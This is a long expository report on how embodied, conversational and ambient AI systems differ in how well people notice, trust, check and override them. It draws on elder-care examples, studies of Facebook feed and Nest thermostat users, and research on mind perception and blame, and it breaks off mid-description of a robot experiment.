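# How the physical form of AI systems affects human oversight

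## The forms AI takes and the steps of human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means watching an AI system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task to a tolerable level. They measure its success by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. A radiologist who corrects a machine-written report on a scan and an operator who watches over driverless cars both oversee AI in this sense.

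The definition does not specify a system's form, which is the way it appears to the people around it. Some systems have physical embodiment, a material body in the same space as the person. People use conversational AI, such as a chatbot or voice assistant, mainly through text or speech. Ambient AI is built into surroundings, devices or infrastructure and acts without anyone addressing it each time. People may be poor at overseeing systems they cannot see, but it is not obvious whether they are, or at what point their oversight fails.

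### One task in three forms

In home care for older people, all three forms of AI have roughly the same job. They are meant to make sure that a person with little help eats, drinks, takes their medicine and does not lie injured on the floor until morning.

Manufacturers like to show AI in embodied form. Hitzemann (2026) reports in *Roboter gegen Einsamkeit?* that the Chinese company UBTECH is selling a humanoid robot aimed particularly at older people, and advertises that it can recognise feelings, hold conversations and keep a person company over the long term. A company in Wuhan announced a free trial of 100 humanoids in ordinary households, according to People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026). ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a much plainer robot that already does useful work in a New Hampshire apartment.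 Stretch 4, a wheeled machine that some people have likened to a coat rack, prompts a man with dementia several times a day to eat lunch, drink water or follow an exercise video on its screen. According to the same article, humanoids are still far from useful in most homes, and one that tripped could hurt a person who cannot get out of the way.

Apart from robotic vacuum cleaners, the nearest thing many older adults have to such a machine is a speaker with a voice assistant like Alexa. It can give the same reminder about lunch but cannot see whether anyone ate.

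The ambient version may never speak to the resident. *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes a district of Hefei, in eastern China, where door sensors and smoke detectors monitor more than 600 older people who live alone. A community worker's phone receives an alert if a door has not moved for 24 hours, a fixed threshold that needs very little intelligence. 林 and 乐 (2026) describe a more sophisticated system in Guangzhou in *老有所依｜毫米波雷达走进卧室，AI打开养老新世界*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The city fits a separate learning model to each participating household's past use of water and electricity. The model raises an alert when consumption stops for a long time or jumps, so the resident does not have to wear a device or press a button.

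People can infer less and less from these appearances about what each system can do, because one model can run all of them. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. People otherwise use models of this kind in a chat window. OpenAI promoted an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, for its skill at operating computers, but *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) recounts that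 within weeks of the release an OpenAI employee had it painting the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. A model that can run software and control a robot could also read data from a house's door sensors, and nobody in the house would be able to tell that it was the same model.

People also can't tell a robot's limits from its body. Every model in the Artificial Analysis test walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at the dishwasher only five dishes ended up in the rack. Someone who watched the robot cross a room without trouble would have learned nothing about how it handles plates. Anthropic found in its own robotics tests that a model's competence depends heavily on how engineers connect it to the machine. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves,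 but completed real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. An observer can't see that connection from the outside either. Aaron Edsinger, whose company makes the Stretch robots, told the Associated Press that a humanoid look sets expectations very high. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since his own robots look plain, but the laundry results support him.

### Six steps of oversight

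Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. The loop starts with someone who already has the job, because in their account oversight "does not arise incidentally" and an organisation has to name the overseers and train them. Nobody has appointed a woman with a smart speaker in her kitchen to oversee it, and much has to happen before she can begin monitoring it. A sequence that covers both her and the professional has six steps.

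1. Notice that a system is present and acting.
2. Judge what kind of thing it is. This step includes agency attribution, which means treating the system as something that intends, decides and can be answerable for what it does. Anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting machines with human traits, feeds into it.
3. Decide how far to rely on the system.
4. Check what it does against some other source of information.
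5. Recognise an error as an error. An automation surprise, an action that the user did not expect and cannot at once explain, may be the first sign of one, or may turn out to be correct behaviour that the user misunderstood.
6. Intervene through an override, meaning any way to stop, correct or take over from the system.

The steps do not have to happen in order. A person can unplug a machine without forming any view of what it is. But failure at an early step usually prevents the later ones, because people do not check a system they have not noticed.

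林 and 乐 describe a night in Wuxi when the later steps of oversight worked. An older woman named Li had a radar device in her home that tracks breathing, heart rate and movement. At 1:10 a.m. on 16 February 2026, it signalled that she had left her bed. An operator at the monitoring service picked up the alert within three seconds, saw on the system's display that nobody was near the device, and rang her three times without an answer. At 1:15 the operator called her family. A relative went to the house and reported at 1:26 that she had slipped in the living room and was grazed, and at 1:29 the operator called an ambulance. The radar had detected only an empty bed, which at that hour usually means a trip to the bathroom. The operator needed the display, the unanswered calls and the relative's visit to judge the situation correctly.

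Li herself did none of this work. This is common with ambient systems, so the individual user's attention and an institution's organised oversight need to be treated separately. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the people who oversee a running system are typically experts in the relevant field or specialists trained to spot AI failures, and few residents are either. Gaube and colleagues divide organised oversight into layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as the Wuxi operator did. Systemic oversight looks at performance over many cases and changes the system. In Guangzhou's version of this, neighbourhood workers verify each alert, and the city passes their findings back to the water and power companies, which use them to retrain the models. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, including the human oversight that the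 EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A well-staffed office can therefore oversee a system that its resident barely notices, while a conspicuous robot in a private kitchen may have only its owner to oversee it.

Even with an overseer in place, a successful intervention requires two conditions, according to Gaube and colleagues. The overseer must be able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and there must be an available action that would reduce the risk with acceptable drawbacks. In Wuxi, the operator had the authority to call an ambulance but could not see into the living room, while the relative could. Had the family lived in another province, the rescue might have come much later, even with the same alert and diligence.

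### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

In everyday speech, people use several terms for the middle of this sequence interchangeably. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. A son trusts the bedroom radar if he expects it to raise the alarm when his mother falls, knowing that it might not. Reliance is a behavior. If the son gives up his nightly phone call, he is relying on the radar. Either can occur without the other. For example, a son who has serious doubts about the device may still rely on it because he lives four hours away and has no better option.

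Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at a given task. A family has calibrated trust if it relies on the radar to detect an empty bed but not to notice a stroke in an armchair, provided that the device is good at the first task and poor at the second. People can also trust a system too much or too little. Guangzhou's models raise alerts when residents travel or go into hospital, and these false alarms take up the time of the workers who verify them. A worker who began to dismiss such alerts without checking them would be trusting the system too little, at least when an alert was correct.

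Automation complacency means checking a system less often than its error rate warrants, so that failures are discovered late or never. For example, a community worker who has seen months of accurate door-sensor reports might stop testing the batteries and take a week to discover that one sensor has died. Automation bias means favouring automated advice over other available information. A carer shows this bias by handing over pills sorted by a dispensing machine although the doctor's note beside them gives a different dose. So does a carer who thinks a resident looks unwell but does nothing because no alarm has sounded. In practice the two overlap, and both look sensible as long as the machine is right.

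### Three kinds of invisibility

To say that people cannot see an AI system may mean any of three things.

Some people may not know that the system exists. Guangzhou enrols only residents who agree to take part, so they know about the meter model, but a visiting niece or a newly hired aide may not. If they do not, the system has *unknown existence* for them, and oversight does not start.

People may know from a notice on the wall that an AI system exists and still be unable to perceive what it is doing now. This is a *hidden state*. The resident who signed the form cannot tell whether the model flagged her this morning, or whether it stopped receiving data last week. *Whether to trust* (2024), a paper on trust in machine learning, makes the related point that AI's role is harder to perceive, even after disclosure, when it is one part of a larger system.

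Or they may see the output but have no means to judge it. Yang Wei, who directs a care home in Shanghai, told 林 and 乐 about a sensor-equipped bed whose sleep report gave an abnormal fatigue index for an 80-year-old resident. The staff sent the resident to hospital, where doctors found complications in several organs. A carer at the bedside could read the index but could hardly have said whether it was correct without the hospital's findings. This is *uncheckable output*, and conversational systems produce it all the time. Anyone can read a fluent answer about whether two medicines are safe together, but a reader without pharmacology training or a reference book can only choose whether to believe it.

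Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for monitoring that only partly match this division. The relevant information must be available, and overseers must detect it and interpret it correctly. A hidden state is a failure of availability if the signal is missing, or of detection if the signal is overlooked. Uncheckable output is mostly a failure of interpretation. Unknown existence has no real counterpart on their list, because an appointed overseer already knows the system exists.

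Separating the three problems matters because a physical body does not solve all of them. People are unlikely to overlook a humanoid robot in the kitchen, so they seldom doubt that it exists. Its movements reveal something about its state, though a robot that stands still might be idle, recording or waiting for a network connection. If it says that the milk is safe to drink, its body does not help anyone verify that. The claim that people oversee unseen systems less well is therefore three claims, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

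### Why forms are hard to compare

Comparing how people treat robots, chatbots and embedded systems does not isolate the effect of form, because these systems differ in many other ways. In the care example, the robot moves around a frail person, the speaker answers questions and the meter model raises alarms, so the task changes with the form. The stakes change as well. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert panel at an engineering congress, points out that a poor recommendation from software may only be inconvenient, while a similar decision by a vehicle or robot can cause immediate physical harm. The systems also differ in reliability, autonomy and how familiar people are with them. The New Hampshire couple deal with their robot several times a day, whereas a household in Guangzhou might go a year without an alarm from its meter model.

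*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), drawing largely on a 2020 review by Glikson and Woolley, reports that trust in robots tends to start low and rise with experience, while trust in virtual and embedded AI tends to start high and fall. It suggests that trust in virtual and embedded AI may fall because the systems don't perform as well as users first expected. If so, part of the pattern is due to reliability rather than form, and a robot that disappointed its users as often might lose their trust in the same way.

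Experiments that hold the task constant are rarer. In *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022) had participants do calculations and recognise emotions after consulting the answers of an AI agent, a social robot or a human. Rated trust in the robot mostly settled between trust in the AI agent and trust in the human. The experiment ran online, so no participant shared a room with the robot. This weakness is widespread. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on machines that apologise for their mistakes, found that most studies of "physical robots" in that field had used video, text or virtual stand-ins, which may weaken any effect of a physical body. The review also describes a 2023 experiment by Pei and colleagues in which participants trusted both a physical robot and a virtual one more than a map interface.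 It found no reported direct difference between the two robots. The added trust seems to come more from dealing with a character than from having a body in the room, although one experiment cannot establish this.

A further difficulty is that most of these results are ratings, while oversight depends on people checking what the system does. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kontogiorgos and colleagues in which trust ratings for a robot and a smart speaker did not differ significantly, yet people were more willing to keep using the robot after a failure. Even willingness to continue doesn't measure how often people looked, what they looked at or how many errors they caught. Because a single model can now talk, run software and drive a body, an experimenter could hold the model, the task and the error rate fixed, change only the form, and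 record these behaviours directly.

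## Whether people notice AI in homes and online services

The first step of oversight is to notice that a system is acting, and one tradition in computer design set out to remove the need to notice. Its founding text is Mark Weiser's *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991). Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre PARC, foresaw hundreds of computers in every room, some of them inside light switches, thermostats and ovens, and wanted people to use them without being aware of them.

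### The case for computers that disappear

Weiser's argument starts from the observation that people stop noticing what they have learned well. A practised reader takes in a street sign without consciously reading it, which leaves attention for the journey. People had already stopped noticing electric motors in the same way. A factory at the turn of the twentieth century typically had a single engine, which drove all its machines through shafts and pulleys. By 1991 the shop manual of a typical car listed 22 motors and 25 solenoids. A driver who concentrated might have been able to tell whenever she activated one, but Weiser saw no point in trying. He also thought the personal computer demanded too much attention and kept people in front of a screen when they could have been with each other.

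People's limited attention is a good reason not to have them keep track of every smart device. A driver who listened for 22 motors in her car would watch the road less well. Someone who tried to keep track of forty smart devices might likewise do worse at watching the one or two that could hurt her.

Weiser did not want computers to vanish for good, either. He and his colleague John Seely Brown later wrote in *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (1996) that a "calm" technology must stay at the edge of attention but move easily to the centre, and that people take control of it by bringing it there. A driver, for example, ignores the hum of the engine but notices an odd noise immediately. They also described a work by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko, who hung eight feet of plastic string from a small motor wired to an office network cable. The string twitched when traffic was light and whirled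 noisily when it was heavy, so people in nearby offices knew how busy the network was without looking at a screen.

The engine is a convenient example because many of its faults make a noise. A thermostat that has switched to its "away" setting by mistake is as quiet as one that has done so correctly. To meet Weiser and Brown's condition, someone would have to build the thermostat an equivalent of the string. Weiser recognized that some unnoticed actions should leave evidence. He warned that a single rogue device could record everything that happened in a room, and he liked a proposal by Jim Morris of Carnegie Mellon University that breaking into a computer should always leave traces, as a burglary does.

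### Facebook users who did not know about the filter

Online services have let researchers measure how many people don't notice a system at all. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. An algorithm decided, as it still does, which of their friends' posts appeared in the news feed. The researchers first asked about it indirectly, by having participants imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something visible to all her friends and say whether the post would appear in their feed.

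Twenty-five of the 40 participants (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left any posts out of their feeds. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. This is unknown existence, the first of the three kinds of invisibility described earlier. Nineteen of the 25 had used at least one of the controls that adjust the feed, so people can use a system's settings without knowing what else the system does.

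Most of the 15 who did know had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that nobody could read everything that hundreds of friends posted. Only three had learned of it from the news or other people. On average, the aware participants opened Facebook 27 times a day and the unaware ones seven times. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew, probably because Facebook showed them how many users each post had reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference, so simple exposure evidently taught people little. The study does not show whether active use led to awareness or awareness led to active use.

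Eslami and her colleagues then showed each participant two columns side by side, one with everything their friends had posted and one with what Facebook had displayed. Many were surprised and some were angry. Eleven discovered they had wrongly believed that particular friends were not posting, had left Facebook, or did not want them to see their posts. When allowed to rearrange the results, participants changed the visibility level of 43% of their friends but only 17% of the individual posts. More than half came to appreciate the filter.

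Two to six months later, 30 of the participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-one said that they now deliberately influenced what they saw, mainly through the feed's settings or by changing whose posts they "liked". Three used Facebook less, including one who had stopped completely. Satisfaction was the same or higher for 24 of the 30. These results are self-reported, there was no control group, and the ten people who did not reply may have changed nothing. Still, the results support the idea that people start to correct a system once they know it is there.

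### What people recognise as AI now

Nearly everyone in 2026 has heard of AI, so it matters more whether they recognise it in the products they use. In a late-2024 Gallup survey, about 99% of Americans used at least one product with AI in it every week, but only 36% realised that AI was involved. The survey counted virtual assistants and navigation among these products (Gallup, 2025; Brookings, *How are Americans using AI*).

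Part of this gap comes from disagreement about what counts as AI. El.kz's *Nine in 10 Americans use AI on their phone* (2026) gives a second-hand report of a survey of 2,000 adults for Samsung. In the survey, 51% did not think they used AI on their phone, but 86% reported using common AI tools daily once they saw a list that included autocorrect and automatic screen brightness. Samsung sells phones with AI features, so it has an interest in a broad definition. More importantly, someone who knows that her screen dims by itself has noticed the system, even if she doesn't call it AI. For oversight, knowing that something is acting on its own matters much more than knowing the technique behind it.

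In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked a larger sample of 5,119 US adults about specific devices for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*. The researchers explained that some thermostats, such as Google's Nest, use AI to learn heating and cooling patterns, and asked people with a thermostat whether theirs was one of these. Thirteen percent said yes, 83% said no and 4% were not sure. For doorbells the figures were 27%, 69% and 4%. Few people were unsure, even though it is often impossible to tell from the outside whether a device uses AI. Pew did not inspect the devices, so it is not known how many of the answers were right.

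People were less sure about the AI summaries at the top of search results. One in ten did not know whether they had ever read one. The summaries are clearly visible, but they resemble the rest of the page, and people can read them without noticing where they came from.

When Pew asked people for the first kind of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 2% virtual assistants, and almost nobody driverless cars. Home appliances did not get their own category. Form therefore does seem to affect what people think of as AI, and chatbots come to mind much more readily than systems built into the home. But the question measured only associations, and people who never think of their thermostat as AI may still notice at once when it malfunctions.

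### Living with a learning thermostat

The Nest thermostat is a good test of whether people notice AI in their homes, because its buyers all knew what they had bought. It went on sale in October 2011 for $249 and was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States with machine learning. It took about a week to turn its owner's adjustments into a heating and cooling schedule, which it then kept revising. Its Auto-Away feature changed to an energy-saving temperature when a motion sensor detected no movement for about two hours. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people from 19 households that had installed a Nest, and ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks.

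These Nest thermostat users were unusually attentive. Most were technically skilled and fond of new gadgets, and they had paid at least six times the price of an ordinary programmable thermostat. They still had trouble telling what the Nest was doing, because they could not see what it had learned or whether it had detected that they were at home.

Most of the Nest thermostat's learning errors came from treating exceptions as habits. A man in California turned the temperature down while his pregnant daughter was visiting, and the Nest added the change to its daily schedule. He had been satisfied with it in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of uninstalling it. Other buyers had enjoyed playing with the dial in the first week, then found that all their adjustments had become part of the schedule. One of them erased the schedule and afterwards limited himself to three adjustments a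 day so that the device would record fewer changes.

Some participants noticed errors by looking through the schedule or the log of when the heating and cooling had run, while others felt the temperature change. A software developer in Arizona was working at home one afternoon when the room grew steadily warmer. He checked the thermostat and found it at around 80°F (27°C) because Auto-Away had come on. He set it back to 73°F and disabled the feature, then walked past the sensor every hour for six hours in case that had not been enough. A week later he found that the air conditioning had been running all day while he was out. He regretted disabling Auto-Away but left it off because he expected it to fail again.

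People took longer to notice the opposite failure, when Auto-Away did not turn on while everyone was out. A woman in Michigan had owned her Nest thermostat for two months when she discovered that Auto-Away had not worked for several days during the hottest week, so she had been cooling an empty house. Four of the ten households that kept diaries wasted energy this way at least once.

Only one of the 19 households abandoned the Nest. Nine participants, many of them with regular routines, said that it remembered their settings well enough, and eight said that the learning worked badly. Even the dissatisfied participants usually left the learning on and corrected the schedule by hand. The corrections did not always work, because people were guessing at the cause. A man in Minnesota deleted the temporary settings that his Nest had stored. When it then stopped learning, he assumed that this was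 his fault. A Texan believed for some time that Auto-Away no longer came on because he had told it too often that he was still at home. Months later he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement.

The study is small and concerns the first version of one product, so its failure rates are weak evidence about thermostats on sale today. Better sensors could solve some of these problems, for example by detecting guests. Yang and Newman doubt that sensors could solve all of them, since some routines are unstable and some events are too rare to form a pattern. They also observed that people lost interest in the schedule once it had settled down. They think people notice most of such a system's changes only afterwards, if at all.

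### What an override tells an observer

More recent work has looked at how often people override automated heating and cooling, and why. Some electricity companies run programmes in which they adjust customers' thermostats for a fixed period when power is scarce. Customers can undo the change, but they lose their reward for taking part. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (Pathak, Kang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 finding that up to 30% of participating households undid the change. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026), an analysis of smart thermostat data from Michigan, cites 2021 research in which smart thermostats alone saved no energy, partly because users overrode the algorithms.

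These overrides are a failure for the electricity company, but they are fairly encouraging for oversight because they show that many people act against a system built into the wall. The households that left the setting alone are harder to interpret. They may have been comfortable, out of the house, eager for the reward or unaware that anything had happened.

In autumn 2023, Pathak and colleagues sent very short questionnaires to the phones of all the adults in 20 homes in Colorado and Massachusetts, some at random times and some just after a person had adjusted the thermostat. In 220 replies, people gave a reason for something they had recently done, such as opening a window, changing their clothes or turning on a fan. In 118 of these, they were reacting to being too hot or too cold. But in 47% of the replies, the reasons were at least partly unrelated to temperature. Nineteen replies involved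 another person, and only one mentioned money.

Counting overrides therefore doesn't measure how often the system is wrong. Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, reviewed 541 studies related to home heating and concluded that the same override can mean that the system predicted wrongly, that a resident wants more control, that two residents have reached a compromise, that somebody is looking after a vulnerable person, or that the household cannot afford the schedule. A company that classifies all of these as inefficient behaviour loses the information it would need to find out what went wrong. It would have to ask residents, as Pathak and colleagues did, and ask them soon after the override, because people don't reliably remember why they touched the thermostat.

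### People who did not install the system

Much less is known about the people in a building who did not choose its technology. Yang and Newman interviewed a second user in only four of their 19 households, and Pathak and colleagues left out children. The limited evidence suggests that other members of a household often treat a learning device as an ordinary one. In many of Yang and Newman's households, they used the Nest just as they had used the old thermostat, possibly without realising that it learned each time they turned the dial. A professor in Colorado thought that his family chose wasteful temperatures, so he set the schedule manually to stop the Nest from learning from them.

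The new device could also lead someone to start controlling the temperature. An office manager in Texas had found her previous thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors, even in summer, instead of adjusting it. With the Nest, she changed the temperature from her phone.

Guests are the most likely to be unaware that a system exists. The pregnant daughter in California wanted a cooler house during her visit, and nothing suggests that she meant to set a rule for the weeks after it. Visitors may encounter AI before they even enter a home. In Pew's survey, 18% of all adults said they had a doorbell with AI, the kind that can recognise a person and send an alert. The alert goes to the owner, not the visitor. Weiser's own picture of the future also takes the owner's point of view. His imaginary heroine, Sal, looks at her window in the morning and sees electronic trails of her neighbours'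 comings and goings, which make her feel cosy. He mentions that privacy conventions rule out video, but he doesn't say what the neighbours can see or switch off.

Children may live with a system for years and know it is there, yet have no user account and little idea of what it measures. Some heating systems use geofencing, which infers from a phone's location whether anyone is at home. Korus-Du and colleagues point out that this automation can turn the heating off while another resident is still in the house. Such a system could easily miss a child without a phone, and the child might not know whom or what to blame for the cold.

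A tenant may know about a system but be unable to control it, if the landlord installed it and kept the password. She feels its effects every day and may pay for them, but she cannot open the schedule. Korus-Du and colleagues note that smart controls can favour the account holder and hide the compromises that a household has made. For this tenant, oversight fails at the last step, intervention, so a notice on the wall would help her much less than it would help a guest. Her wish for more say is probably common, since about six in ten adults in Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives* (2025) wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

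### Discomfort as a warning

Whether residents notice the AI in a house may not matter much, because they feel its effects. They don't need an app to tell them that a room is cold or that a light has gone out while they are reading. The developer in Arizona caught his thermostat's mistake within an afternoon, and more than half of the reasons that Pathak and colleagues collected involved discomfort.

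Discomfort can reveal an error that doesn't show up in the system's own data. Conventional thermostats measure air temperature, but a person beside a cold window also loses heat to the glass by radiation. She can be chilly while the thermostat correctly shows that the room has reached its target. Korus-Du and colleagues treat the measurement and the feeling as answers to different questions, neither of which can replace the other.

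But discomfort alerts people to an error only if they are home to feel it, and many errors cause none. The woman in Michigan was out, so she could not feel that her house was being cooled. The Californian's heating stayed on longer than he would have chosen, which was expensive but comfortable. Another Nest owner learned only from the log that his air conditioning was running for ten or more hours a day. When he raised the setting by one degree, the running time fell to six or seven hours. Carbon dioxide or fine particles can also build up in a badly ventilated home, and residents need a sensor to judge the levels reliably.

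Even when people do feel a change, its timing can mislead them. Adjusting the thermostat alters energy use at once, but the room's temperature may take a long time to change, and by then the resident may have opened a window or turned the dial again. Korus-Du and colleagues report that feeling in control can also make people more willing to accept a room before its temperature has changed, so a resident who feels better after pressing a button has not necessarily corrected anything.

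A different failure occurs when residents notice a problem but the organisation monitoring their energy use does not. A family that cannot pay for heating may keep its home at an unhealthy temperature all winter. The meter then records low consumption, and Korus-Du and colleagues warn that analysts can mistake this for successful energy saving.

A person who feels that something is wrong still has to connect it with the system. The Facebook users who thought a friend had dropped them felt the effects of the filter but blamed the friend.

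## How form affects whether AI is seen as an agent and who is blamed

The Facebook users who blamed a friend when posts were missing did not know that an algorithm was involved. But even people who know about a system may not see it as the source of what happened, and until they do, they have no reason to complain about it or to contact the company that made it with a complaint. People see some machines as agents much more readily than others.

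### Why people see minds in machines

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three factors to explain why people anthropomorphise some things and not others. *Elicited agent knowledge* is what people know about humans and apply to anything that reminds them of one. An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Epley works, describes this as automatic and says that eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger it. *Effectance motivation* is people's wish to understand and predict events around them. *Anthropomorphism of Robots* (Crowell, Deska and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people watched a video of two dogs and tended to attribute more human qualities to the less predictable one. *Sociality motivation* is the desire for company, which leads lonely people to look for it in things as well as in other people.

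A humanoid robot's head, arms and hands remind people of a human before it has done anything. A chatbot has no body, but a lonely person can talk to it. A thermostat has no human shape and offers no company, so according to the theory, people should look for a mind in it mainly when they cannot explain its behaviour. The Texan who thought he had corrected his Nest too often may have been doing this. He might have explained a resentful employee's behaviour in the same way, although his explanation was also a sensible guess about a device that learns. If the theory is right, people see an agent in an ambient system mostly after it has surprised them.

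A second idea, that "computers are social actors", concerns behaviour more than belief. It holds that people apply their ordinary social habits to computers without deciding to. For example, someone may thank a voice assistant for a weather forecast without believing that it likes to be thanked. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, distinguish this unconscious response from anthropomorphism, which they treat as intentional. They also cite later work suggesting that the response may develop with repeated exposure and depend on how new the technology is.

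Chatbots give people many social cues because conversation is a social activity. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that once a company presents a language model as an assistant or companion, users easily bring a set of social expectations to it. A humanoid robot can also use gaze and gesture. A thermostat with a dial gives almost no social cues, though it would give more if it spoke.

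People's attitudes to AI are hard to measure because how they habitually treat a system can differ from what they believe about it. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users consistently ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they said had none. They did so most reliably when the system used language and responded to what they had said. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) notes a similar difference in research on robots, where indirect tests of whether people perceive a mind often give different results from asking them directly. A survey can therefore miss people who deny that a chatbot has intentions but treat it as though it does.

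### Agency and experience

People perceive mind along more than one dimension. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) analysed 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, several adults, a frog, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters on a single mental capacity or personal judgement. For example, respondents to one survey judged whether a five-year-old girl is more or less likely than a chimpanzee to be able to feel pain.

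The researchers averaged the ratings and examined which of the 18 capacities rose and fell together across characters, which gave two groups. *Experience* includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and joy, and accounted for 88% of the variation. *Agency* includes self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought, and accounted for another 8%. Respondents saw God as having a lot of agency but little experience. They saw Kismet as having moderate agency and little experience, and a dog as having the reverse.

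Respondents' judgments of blame were more closely related to agency than to experience. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Only one of the 13 characters was a machine, so these figures mostly describe how people rank humans, animals and God. They do not establish that people will want to punish a machine more as it becomes better at planning. Other psychologists have divided perceived minds differently, including Weisman and colleagues, who found three dimensions that they called body, heart and mind.

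On Gray and colleagues' map, a humanoid robot probably belongs near Kismet. A chatbot communicates, remembers and plans, which are signs of agency, and it can also describe feelings. A learning thermostat remembers and, modestly, plans, but hardly anyone would think it can feel cold. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* distinguishes this operational agency from the stronger kind that involves intention or responsibility. The Arizona developer could disable his Nest's Auto-Away feature without blaming the thermostat.

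### What people credit to chatbots and robots

Surveys about whether chatbots and other AI systems have experiences give very different figures, depending on the question. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming found that two-thirds of 300 US respondents thought tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness and could have experiences such as feelings and memories (University of Waterloo, *Is AI conscious?*, 2024). *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that one in five US adults in 2023 believed some AI was already sentient. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 US adults in May 2024 how likely it was that any AI system had subjective experience. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16%.

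These results conflict less than they appear to. Someone who thinks ChatGPT might have slight feelings is included in the two-thirds, but could still answer 5% when asked for a probability. Dreksler and colleagues also gave respondents a definition of subjective experience, which may have made them more careful. On a strict reading of the question, most Americans in 2024 did not think that AI had feelings, but many were unwilling to rule it out. All three surveys are at least two years old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in Colombatto and Fleming's study, people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it, so the figures may have risen as people used it more. The correlation could also arise because people who already saw a mind in ChatGPT chose to talk to it more.

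*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) reports that experts widely hold that current chatbots are not conscious or that the evidence is inconclusive. Ordinary users seem to respond to how a chatbot talks. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression did more than apparent knowledge to make a chatbot seem conscious, although the same cue made it seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* lists "I might be wrong", an emotional tone and references to a personal past as examples of such cues. A company can add or remove all of these without changing what the system can do.

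People can evidently see a mind in a machine that has no body, but it is harder to say whether a body helps. Łukasik and Gut (2025) found in *From robots to chatbots* that research comparing different forms of AI is still limited. The available figures also come from different questions asked years apart. Kismet was a robotic head that could make faces and babble. A humanoid that runs a current language model might score much higher than Kismet on both dimensions, but it would be difficult to tell how much of the increase came from its body.

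The way an AI is described, as well as its appearance, affects how people see it. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, Pauketat and colleagues described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling it sentient increased participants' sense that it had a mind and their moral concern for it more than calling it autonomous did. Calling it autonomous made it seem more threatening. Calling it sentient also made it seem more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the reverse. A company that advertises a chatbot as caring may therefore lead customers to assume that it also makes its own decisions.

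People also differ in how strongly they tend to anthropomorphise. *Who Sees Human?* reports a measure of this tendency, and the tendency predicted how much responsibility people assigned to an agent and how much they trusted it. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same robot was to blame for a broken plate.

### A robot with a person behind it

Crowell and colleagues found that a plain robot under someone else's control appeared more human than a humanoid robot acting on its own, the opposite of what they had expected. They showed 99 undergraduates a video, about three and a half minutes long, of a student talking with either Nao, a humanoid less than two feet tall, or PeopleBot, a five-foot machine with cameras and small grippers. Both robots had the same voice and followed the same script. Before the video, an experimenter told each participant either that the robot was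 fully autonomous or that a person was controlling it from another room.

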